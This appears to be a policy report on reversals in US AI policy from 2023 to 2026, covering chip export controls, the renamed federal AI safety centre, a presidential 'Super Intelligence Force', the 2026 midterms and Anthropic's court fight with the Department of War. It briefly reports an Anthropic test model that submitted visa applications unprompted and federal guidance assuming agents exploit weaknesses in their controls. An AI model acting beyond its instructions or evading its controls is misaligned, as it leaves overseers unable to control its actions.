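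Biden's officials wanted to keep the training of the best models in the United States and allied countries, and to stop China from buying chips through third countries. Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, objected that the rule would send customers to Chinese suppliers. Governments in the middle group disliked their placement.

Companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would formally withdraw it later, partly because it had insulted dozens of friendly countries. Any country that had signed a security agreement that spring would have earned a larger allowance, but only under this unenforced rule. On 15 May Trump announced a very large data-centre campus in the United Arab Emirates, which Biden had put in the middle group. In July he ordered a programme to promote exports of American AI with federal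 financing, as AGORA's *Executive Order on Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) records. In about six months the government had gone from rationing American chips abroad to subsidising their sale.

### Chips for China

The Trump administration reversed itself on chip sales to China. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weakened chip, to stay just inside the export limits the Biden administration set in October 2023. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. This in practice stopped the sales, and Nvidia wrote off 4.5 billion dollars. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the administration said it would grant the licences. In August Trump confirmed that the government would take 15% of the revenue from these sales. The Chinese government then discouraged Chinese companies from buying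 the chip.

On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the United States. By the government's measure of processing power, the H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for such chips and began judging each application separately, though the most powerful chips stayed off limits. A laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first, and a company could ship China no more than half as many as it sold to American customers.

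All of this happened under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the president wide power over exports and exempts his officials from the usual public consultation and much of the usual court review. The Act forbids fees for export licences, and the constitution forbids taxes on exports. The administration avoided both bans by charging a 25% tariff when the chips, most of them made in Taiwan, entered the United States for testing.

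The United States leads in AI largely because it has far more computing power, and selling chips to China reduces that advantage. In January 2025 the government wanted the largest possible lead, but by December it was allowing these sales. The argument for them is that China may build its own chip industry more slowly if its companies can buy from Nvidia, and Nvidia can spend the revenue on research. Democrats have opened an investigation into how the department approved the sales, according to *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a note from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients.

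### An institute with three names

In November 2023 Biden's Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute tested models and wrote voluntary guidance for companies. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release.

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, he complained that censorship and regulation had been imposed in the name of national security, and promised that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The standards had been voluntary, so they had placed little limit on developers. The centre kept working on security risks and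 voluntary agreements with developers, gave more attention to foreign models, and tested DeepSeek in April 2026.

By mid-October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 16 October it and two other federal agencies published ten practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent acts without instructions. According to *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* in the National Law Review, the practices include assuming that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in their controls, and starting or resuming a training run only when the developer's leaders are satisfied about the risks. This looks much like the work of an AI safety institute. WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how changes in staff and leadership have affected the centre's ability and independence, and the answer will be better evidence of continuity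 than the name.

### The safety review that came back

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up a government review of the most advanced models before their release. Biden had required developers of the largest models to share their test results, and Trump had abolished that requirement on his first day back in office. The new review is voluntary, unlike Biden's reporting requirement, so PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* overstates the change by calling it "a full circle".

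The administration did not present the order as a retreat. The order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens with Trump praising himself for removing the constraints Biden had put on developers. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins its list of achievements with the end of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies".

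The technology had changed. Anthropic had recently built Mythos, a model that it considered too dangerous to release widely and shared only with trusted partners such as banks and large technology companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also welcomed it, with some criticism. It was probably right that a government that had just won an election by promising to deregulate AI could change its mind.

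### The accord and the new name

Trump invited the heads of the large technology companies to lunch on 29 September 2026, and the meeting produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) lists the signatories as Trump, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Tesla, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Amodei signed even though the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic from its work. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but are not on the list.

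The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities, and whether the models behave as intended, both during training and after release. They also agreed to hire independent outside assessors and to set up board committees that read the assessors' reports and make sure problems are fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, so a company that broke it would risk embarrassment and the president's anger. That could be serious for a company that needs federal contracts, depending on who is president and what else the company has done to please him.

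On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which Hindustan Times published in full in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, reports and websites. They need not change older documents, and the order cannot change the words of statutes. The meaning stays the same, since "Super Intelligence" covers whatever counts as artificial intelligence in section 9401 of title 15 of the US Code. This definition applies until a later president or Congress replaces it.

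Congress passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act as part of a large defence bill, which Trump vetoed in December 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI. Both chambers overrode the veto, and the Act became law on 1 January 2021. It provided for a White House office, a committee of agencies and an advisory committee on AI. Biden's 2023 order and Trump's 2025 and 2026 orders all took their definition of AI from it. The Act is probably the most stable piece of federal AI policy, although its main programme expires after ten years. In January 2026 the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee held a hearing partly to prepare a renewal, with *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) as its charter.

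### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names three vice-chairs:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering
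- Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office

Vice-President JD Vance, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members of the force, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government.

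The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force report to "the President of the United States (ME!)" and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to a Trump post quoted in Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. None of them reports to Congress on the Force's work, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission had to keep a congressional committee informed.

The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, and its recommendations are due 120 days later, around 12 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that members discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting. They agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Michael is building a system through which companies would warn the government of breaches and hacks. The Force's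 first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification. But Trump gave the Force no independent enforcement or regulatory powers, so it must work through agencies that have them (STL.News, 2026).

The Department of Justice is one agency that does. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes a memorandum of 13 October that created a matching group there. When the group asks, federal prosecutors should notify it before they bring charges in a case involving AI. Such coordination is ordinary in large bureaucracies, but it also gives the president's appointees early notice of any case against a company that he likes or dislikes.

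Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, complained that the Force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. She is right that the strategy isn't durable. The charter allows the work to be extended or transferred elsewhere after 120 days, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, and Trump or any successor could close the Force at once.

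### The midterm elections

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Their House total reached 260 of 435 seats on 3 December, when a recount in Minnesota confirmed their last gain by just over 300 votes, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. The Republicans had 173 and were the favourites to win the remaining two in Louisiana runoffs on 12 December. In the Senate the Democrats rose from 47 to 56 of 100 seats by taking nine from the Republicans, the most since 1958, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026).

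Voters were mostly angry about things other than AI. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) attributes the result to high prices, the war with Iran and concern about corruption. AI ranked low among voters' concerns in polls collected by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours light regulation. In an October poll by *The New York Times* and Siena, fewer than 1% of voters called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress. Gallup found that voters ranked AI tenth out of eleven issues.

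Other polls make AI look far more important. In NBC's exit polls, 55% of voters in Ohio, 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Nationally, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans said the same, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The two kinds of poll are compatible, because voters asked about one issue at a time can call nearly all of them major, but they can name only one as their top issue. AI probably changed few votes by itself, though it may have mattered in close races and local ballots. Ohio alone passed 21 measures restricting data centres.

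This Congress will change AI policy, though voters did not elect it mainly for that purpose. Changes of power usually work this way, which matters for every plan for AI dominance. A leading state could change how it uses its lead because petrol became expensive or a war went badly.

Some of the new majority want to give up the AI race. The day after the election, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, put a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence at the top of her party's agenda, and the chair of the Progressive Caucus agreed. Others want to widen the American lead, including James Talarico, the new Democratic senator from Texas, who has called for stronger controls on chip exports. Trump says he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence".

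### What the new Congress can do

Passing laws will be hard. Most bills first need 60 votes in the Senate to end a filibuster, in which a minority prevents a vote by refusing to end debate, so the Democrats would need four Republicans. The president can then veto any bill, and Congress can override him only with two thirds of each chamber. If everyone voted, that would take 290 representatives and 67 senators, so the Democrats would need 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump said before the election that he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, though he later said he might cooperate on health care.

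The easiest way around a veto is to put AI provisions into a bill that both parties want, as members did with the defence bill that became law by override in 2021. The National Law Review expects members to do the same next year with defence or spending bills. It thinks children's online safety and limits on chip exports have the best chance, because both have Republican supporters. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has also proposed making AI developers liable for harm. Democrats disagree about whether to license AI companies, charter them like banks or make it easier to sue them.

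From 3 January 2027 the majority can investigate without Trump's consent. Committee chairs can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, and House Democrats have already asked five leading AI companies to report safety incidents to them within 48 hours. Congress can also withhold funding, but doing so risks a government shutdown. It can therefore learn much more about the Super Intelligence Force than the Force would volunteer, but it can hardly make the Force do anything. In the 1940s, most members of Congress learned less than that about the atomic stockpile.

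A divided Congress also leaves more AI policy to the states. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill, and in December 2025 Trump signed an order against such laws. An order cannot repeal a state's statute, and Democrats in Congress are unlikely to help him override one. California, New York and Illinois all require the largest developers to publish safety plans. Scott Wiener, who wrote the California law, won a House seat in November.

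### What changed and what lasted

The main reversals since 2023 are these:

| Policy | Where it came from | Began | Reversed | Reversed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports on the largest models | Biden's order, using the 1950 Act | October 2023 | January 2025 | The next government |
| The AI Safety Institute's name and stated mission | Commerce Department | November 2023 | June 2025 | The next government |
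| Chip limits for most of the world | Commerce Department, using the 2018 Act | January 2025 | May 2025 | The next government |
| Ban on H200-class chips for China | Commerce Department, using the 2018 Act | October 2022 | December 2025 | The next government, after keeping it for 11 months |
| Ban on H20 chips for China | Commerce Department, using the 2018 Act | April 2025 | July 2025 | The same government |
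| No federal safety review before release | Trump's revocation of Biden's order | January 2025 | June 2026 | The same government |
| The name CAISI | Commerce Department | June 2025 | By October 2026 | The same government |

Three of the seven reversals happened without a change of government, and none needed a vote in Congress. An ally or rival that watched only American elections would not have anticipated those three. The count depends on what one includes, and two of the entries are partly changes of name. Still, the reversal that cost a company the most money, on the H20, came from a government that changed its mind within three months.

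The parts of AI policy that lasted have mostly been laws, staff and shared aims. Agencies still use the 2021 definition of AI. Export controls still rest on the 2018 Act, and the ban on selling China the best chips survived both the change of party and the deal over the H200. Federal staff still test models in the office Biden created. Both presidents wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, an aim that the newest members of Congress are beginning to question.

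### How long a promise would last

These reversals matter most to countries that rely on an American promise. Suppose a president promises an ally permanent access to the leading American models, by executive agreement and without Congress, so the ally gives up building its own. How long can the ally expect the promise to last?

The presidency changed party in six of the nine elections from 1992 to 2024. At that rate, if the promise ends whenever the party changes, it has a one in three chance of surviving each election and about a 4% chance of surviving three. Three elections cover at most twelve years, and an ally that had dismissed its engineers and sold its data centres might need much of that time to replace them.

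The estimate is rough. It rests on only nine elections, and the ten before them, from 1952 to 1988, changed the president's party only five times. Using all nineteen raises a promise's chance of surviving three elections to about 7%. Election results also aren't independent of one another. Since 1952 a party has lost the White House after a single term only in 1980, 2020 and 2024, so a promise made early in a first term used to be fairly safe for eight years. Most importantly, new presidents keep many of their predecessors' promises. The next table shows how much this changes the estimate, still assuming that the party changes in two elections out of three.

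| Share of party changes that end the promise | Survives one election | Survives two | Survives three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33% | 11% | 4% |
| Half | 67% | 44% | 30% |
| One in five | 87% | 75% | 65% |

For an ordinary trade arrangement, the bottom row may be about right. For a promise about the most powerful technology in the world, which the two parties already dispute, the middle or top row is probably closer. The government that made the promise can also drop it, as it did with chips. If the chance of that is one in four each term, the middle row's 30% falls to about 13%.

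If an American president promised not to use a lead in AI to disable China's nuclear forces, Chinese planners would also have to consider whether the president in 2041 would keep that promise.

### Why statutes and treaties do better

Repealing a statute normally takes a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. One party held the presidency and both chambers for about 14 of the 34 years from 1993 to 2026. The party in control also had 60 Senate votes for only a few months, in 2009 and early 2010. About six presidents or parties hostile to a promise in a statute would have come to power over that period, but one party could therefore almost never have repealed it alone. However, a simple majority of senators could abolish the filibuster for legislation, which would make repeal much easier.

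A statute protects only what is written into it. The Export Control Reform Act has been in force throughout, but Congress left the choice of chips and countries to the executive, so every reversal on chips happened under it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had the same weakness. To make a later president share a system with allies, Congress would have to write that he "shall" share it, not that he "may", and courts would have to be willing to enforce that. Legislatures can also repeal statutes, as Colorado did when it replaced its 2024 AI law, the first comprehensive one passed by a state.

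Treaties need the consent of two thirds of the senators, so both parties usually have to agree. The North Atlantic Treaty has been in force since 1949, through all eleven changes of party in the White House since Truman. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote. Trump took the United States out, Biden brought it back, and Trump took it out again. Some of this difference comes from the agreements' political support, not their legal form. The Senate approved the North Atlantic Treaty because most Americans of both parties wanted the alliance, and it would not have approved Paris. An unpopular promise might not last as long, even if someone managed to put it in a treaty.

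Presidents can also leave treaties on their own. Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court declined to stop him in 1979, and later presidents left two arms-control treaties with Moscow. Worried about NATO, Congress passed a law in December 2023 that forbids a president to withdraw from it without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an Act of Congress. No court has tested the law. An agreement among several states would make leaving more politically damaging, but an AI-dominant state could withstand that damage better than any other state.

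### Why turnover is also a safeguard

A president cannot bind his successors on AI, which makes American promises unreliable but also protects Americans. If he could, he might commit them to a bad policy or to an arrangement that kept his friends in control. Biden's chip limits came out a week before he left office, and their opponents could undo them with an announcement. Supporters of safety reviews could also get one by announcement when the next government turned out to want one after all.

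The prospect of turnover also restrains a president while in office. At the recent rate, a president who builds an office that can monitor AI companies, steer prosecutions and direct the strongest models should expect to hand it to the other party within a term or two. That is a good reason not to build it, or to build it with inspectors and limits. The losing party can wait four years instead of fighting, because it has a fair chance of getting the same powers back. Roman politicians lost that assurance in the first century BC, and some used armies to take power.

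The restraint is weaker than it sounds. It has not made any president give up sole authority over nuclear weapons, and a president who expects to leave has less reason to care about what he leaves behind. It also depends on the successor actually taking control. Trump could reverse Biden's AI policy by signing an order on 20 January 2025 because thousands of officials accepted that he was president and began following his instructions. Four years earlier, he had tried to stay in office after losing, and officials, judges and his vice-president refused to help. Whether turnover could still correct a government that ran its agencies with AI depends on whether the systems would start following the new president's instructions on inauguration day, as the officials did.

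## Anthropic v. Department of War

Like officials, a company that builds AI models can refuse a president, either by not supplying the models or by attaching conditions. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without a person deciding. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused to change its position, the department banned Anthropic's products from military work and Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using them. A court in San Francisco ruled against the government in August, but a month later a court in Washington upheld the military ban under a different law.

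### A contract with two limits

The two sides agree on most of the facts set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Department of War had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it won a two-year agreement with the department worth up to $200 million.

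Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for ordinary customers. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two bans were only written terms, because once Anthropic had delivered a model, it could not see the department's prompts, change the model or switch it off. If officers had broken the terms, the company would probably have needed an insider to report it.

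In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary who now also helps run the Super Intelligence Force, traded draft clauses by email from December. Amodei defended the weapons ban because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to choose whom to kill, an objection that a better model could remove. He defended the surveillance ban by arguing that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", an objection that gets stronger as models improve.

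On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include the words "any lawful use". The same month Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and newspapers began to report on the negotiations.

### From the ultimatum to the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which lets the government keep a supplier's products out of sensitive systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, the Korean War law behind Biden's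 reporting rule, to make the company provide Claude without limits. It is hard to see how both threats could be sincere, because the government would have to consider Claude both a security risk and essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

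At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. Departments that relied on it had six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that wanted to dictate how the military fights. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label. He also said that no company that did business with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even activity unrelated to defence. On the face of it, a bank with one army contract could not have lent Anthropic money. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon with AI.

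The official reasons came afterwards. Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic, dated his four-page risk assessment Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The department's rules assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael said reorganisations in 2025 had moved the job to his office. On 4 March Anthropic received the letter declaring it a risk to national security. The same morning Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

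### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. The first law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that foreign suppliers might hide malicious code in military equipment. The second law, section 4713 of title 41, is part of a 2018 law on the security of government purchases and covers more kinds of behaviour.

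| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
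| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin held that section 3252 covers covert acts, and that a company that openly refuses a contract term is not a saboteur. Michael had warned in his assessment that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not access a model after delivery, and the government offered nothing to contradict it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin answered that many other suppliers could do the same, and that Anthropic differed from them only in its public disagreement with the department.

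She also found that Hegseth had skipped steps that Congress required. He had to consider less drastic measures and explain to congressional committees why they would not work, but the six identical letters he sent them did not include that explanation.

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Trump had appointed both. They had to decide whether Anthropic might "otherwise manipulate" the department's systems. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which takes the quotation from Anthropic's later petition. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates the product's design and operation when it trains Claude not to do certain things, whatever its reasons. The majority accepted that Lin could reasonably find no bad motive, National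 Law Review reports, but held that section 4713 doesn't require one.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, appointed by an earlier Republican president, dissented. She argued that "or otherwise manipulate" covers only deceptive or subversive acts because the words before it describe sabotage and malice, just as a rule against "punching, kicking or otherwise touching" another player doesn't ban handshakes. She warned that under the majority's reading the government could apply the label to any contractor that enforced a restriction officials disliked, even a lawful one imposed in good faith. Lawyers writing in National Law Review add that a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay could count as a risk, because it might "deny" the government access.

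The majority's argument from the text is that Congress replaced "an adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate" when it wrote the 2018 law, instead of copying the 2010 wording. But it is hard to believe that Congress meant to cover ordinary product design by putting one vague verb at the end of a list of hostile acts. Henderson's reading seems more natural, although two of the three judges disagreed.

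### Whether the government was punishing speech

The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The First Amendment forbids officials to punish a company for its public statements, and Lin ruled that they had done so. The two bans had been in Anthropic's terms for two years, and nobody in the department had called them a risk. In his assessment, Michael described the danger as growing when Anthropic began acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment on social media the day after Amodei's public refusal, before anyone had written the assessment that was meant to justify it.

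The majority in Washington found no link between the ban and Anthropic's views. The department had worked with the company through its years of public campaigning for AI regulation, and kept negotiating after Amodei's essay. The dispute was about a contract term the department considered essential. The court had already named Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for the decision in an April order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints. The ultimatum of 24 February is good evidence for the majority's finding, since Hegseth asked Anthropic to accept a clause, not to stop speaking publicly.

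The courts disagreed partly because they were judging different acts. The Washington court reviewed only the exclusion of Claude from military supply, while Lin also reviewed Trump's order to the whole government and Hegseth's order to contractors. A contract dispute explains why the department stopped buying Claude, but not why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop or why a contractor's unrelated dealings with Anthropic should matter. The government's lawyers conceded that no law allowed Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity. When Lin asked whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, the government's lawyer would not say yes or no.

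In San Francisco, Anthropic argued that Trump had no power to tell every agency to drop a supplier, but Lin held that it had not shown this. She blocked the agencies from carrying out the order because it was retaliation and because the company had no chance to answer first. A later president who gave a non-retaliatory reason and a few weeks' notice might be able to issue the same order lawfully.

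### What has happened since

Lin had first blocked all the government's measures on 26 March, and the Washington court refused on 8 April to suspend the ban under the other law. So by mid-April Anthropic was excluded from defence contracts but could still work with other agencies, MeriTalk reported. The two final rulings left this largely unchanged. Contractors must not use Claude in their work on defence contracts. It is less clear whether they may use it for payroll or accounts, and National Law Review advises them to treat the ban as an active requirement until a court or the department changes it.

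The government's actions were less consistent than its legal position. On 7 April Anthropic announced that selected partners could use its Mythos model for defence against hackers. Ten days later Amodei held talks at the White House about working together on it. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Department of War, started using the model at around the same time. On 3 June the department nevertheless reaffirmed that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. Foretek (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* that the company filed a second petition against that decision, and the court joined it to the first. Amodei signed the White House accord four days after Anthropic lost in Washington.

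On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). A week later Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defence secretary, supported the request, as did other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

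The full court had not announced a decision when Morse (2026) predicted, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it would probably rehear the case. He points out that in three major cases since 2018, the court reversed panels that had sided with the executive. These cases show that the court is willing to overrule such panels, but they are weak evidence of the odds without a count of the petitions it denied, and appeals courts deny most petitions. Whoever loses can ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

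Congress could settle the matter more directly by defining "manipulate" or setting its own limits on surveillance with AI. A Senate bill covers how large AI suppliers to the Pentagon report incidents, so it would leave open who decides what the military may do with their models.

### The best argument for the department

Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of Anthropic. If Americans want to ban a military use of AI, they can elect a Congress that bans it, and until then the elected government decides what to do within the law. Hegseth made this point about "unelected tech executives", and Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks.

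The argument holds whether or not one trusts Trump or Amodei. If the company with the best model belonged to a man with factories in China, and his terms forbade using the model to defend Taiwan, few of Anthropic's supporters would want his contract to bind the military. A company whose leaders can decide which lawful operations go ahead has some of the power that this report calls factional capture.

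Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Contract terms can be disputed. For example, a missile defence system that fires faster than a person can react might count as lethal autonomous warfare, and nobody wants lawyers debating that during an attack. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception. The Washington court also mentioned a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation already under way abroad. Amodei had told the department before the ban that he had no objection to that use, but a commander could still reasonably dislike the uncertainty.

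The department has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, it objected to the principle that a supplier could set limits at all.

All of this is a good reason to buy from another supplier. Lin agreed that the department could choose its own suppliers, and Amodei had offered to help with the change. The Washington majority gave a reason for going further within the military. Claude was already inside many contractors' systems, and reviewing each one would have been slow and uncertain, so Hegseth could prefer a "clean break". That reason applies to removing Claude from defence work, but nobody has offered a good reason for stopping a defence contractor from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, such as selling it office furniture.

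### The best argument for Anthropic

"All lawful uses" is a strong limit only if the law itself is strong. American agencies can buy records of people's movements from data brokers without a warrant. Until recently this mattered less, because people had to read the records and no agency could employ enough of them to follow 340 million Americans. An AI model could combine location data, purchases and posts into a file on everyone. Each step might be lawful, because the judges and legislators who wrote the rules assumed nobody could do all of them at once.

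If models did the reading, surveillance would no longer depend on officials who could refuse, and the company supplying the model would be one of the few outsiders whose agreement the government still needed. On this view, Anthropic was refusing as a reluctant officer would have, and the government's response was meant to deter other companies from doing the same. Lin thought the decision to punish the company on social media before the formal process began made little sense except as a way to "make a public example" of it.

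It would be a mistake to rely heavily on this particular company. Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions in the same negotiation, and a new chief executive could drop the last two. Nobody outside the company chose its limits, and nobody could have made it keep them. Its refusal may also have been good for business. The Washington court noted that the company's value had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the ban, although by then Lin's injunction had blocked the worst of the measures.

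There is also no public evidence that the department planned to spy on Americans with Claude. The argument for Anthropic is stronger as a warning about later governments. An official's statement about what he intends holds only while he is in office, but the department's new clause would let any successor do whatever the law then allowed.

### What the courts protected

Lin's first injunction came 27 days after Trump's post and required the agencies to stop enforcing his order. Ant Group had no such recourse in China. The American courts gave Anthropic a hearing, access to the government's internal assessment and, in one of two cases, a victory.

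But they protected only the company, not its two limits. Both courts accepted that the department could switch to a supplier with fewer objections. No judge ruled on whether mass surveillance with AI would be lawful, because nobody had asked for a ruling on it. To get one, someone would have to show that the government had watched them, which is difficult if the programme is secret.

The judges in Washington were also reluctant to interfere during a war. In April, they refused to suspend the ban during what they called "an active military conflict". They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them, against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI. Henderson, who would later dissent, sat on that panel. At the hearing in May, Katsas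 and Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI was itself a reason to defer. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box". Almost any decision about advanced AI could qualify for deference on these grounds, and a government that treated its lead in AI as a permanent matter of national security could ask for it every time.

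Congress also had a role, because the law required Hegseth to tell its committees what alternatives he had considered. He did not tell them, and they did not ask for more information. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was similarly passive in the 1940s.

### What a refusal achieves when others will sell

Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI's announcement a few days later suggests he was right. Anthropic's refusal did not force the department to give up any use of AI. Amodei told his staff in a memo that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater", but he was angry, he was describing a competitor, and the memo was not meant for publication.

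Suppose five companies can supply a good enough model, and each has an even chance of refusing some abusive use. The government is stopped only if all five refuse, which would happen about 3% of the time if they decided independently. With a single supplier, the chance is 50%. In practice, companies do not decide independently, and the government can pressure them. If seeing a competitor blacklisted lowers each company's chance of refusing from 50% to 30%, the chance that all five refuse falls to about 0.25%.

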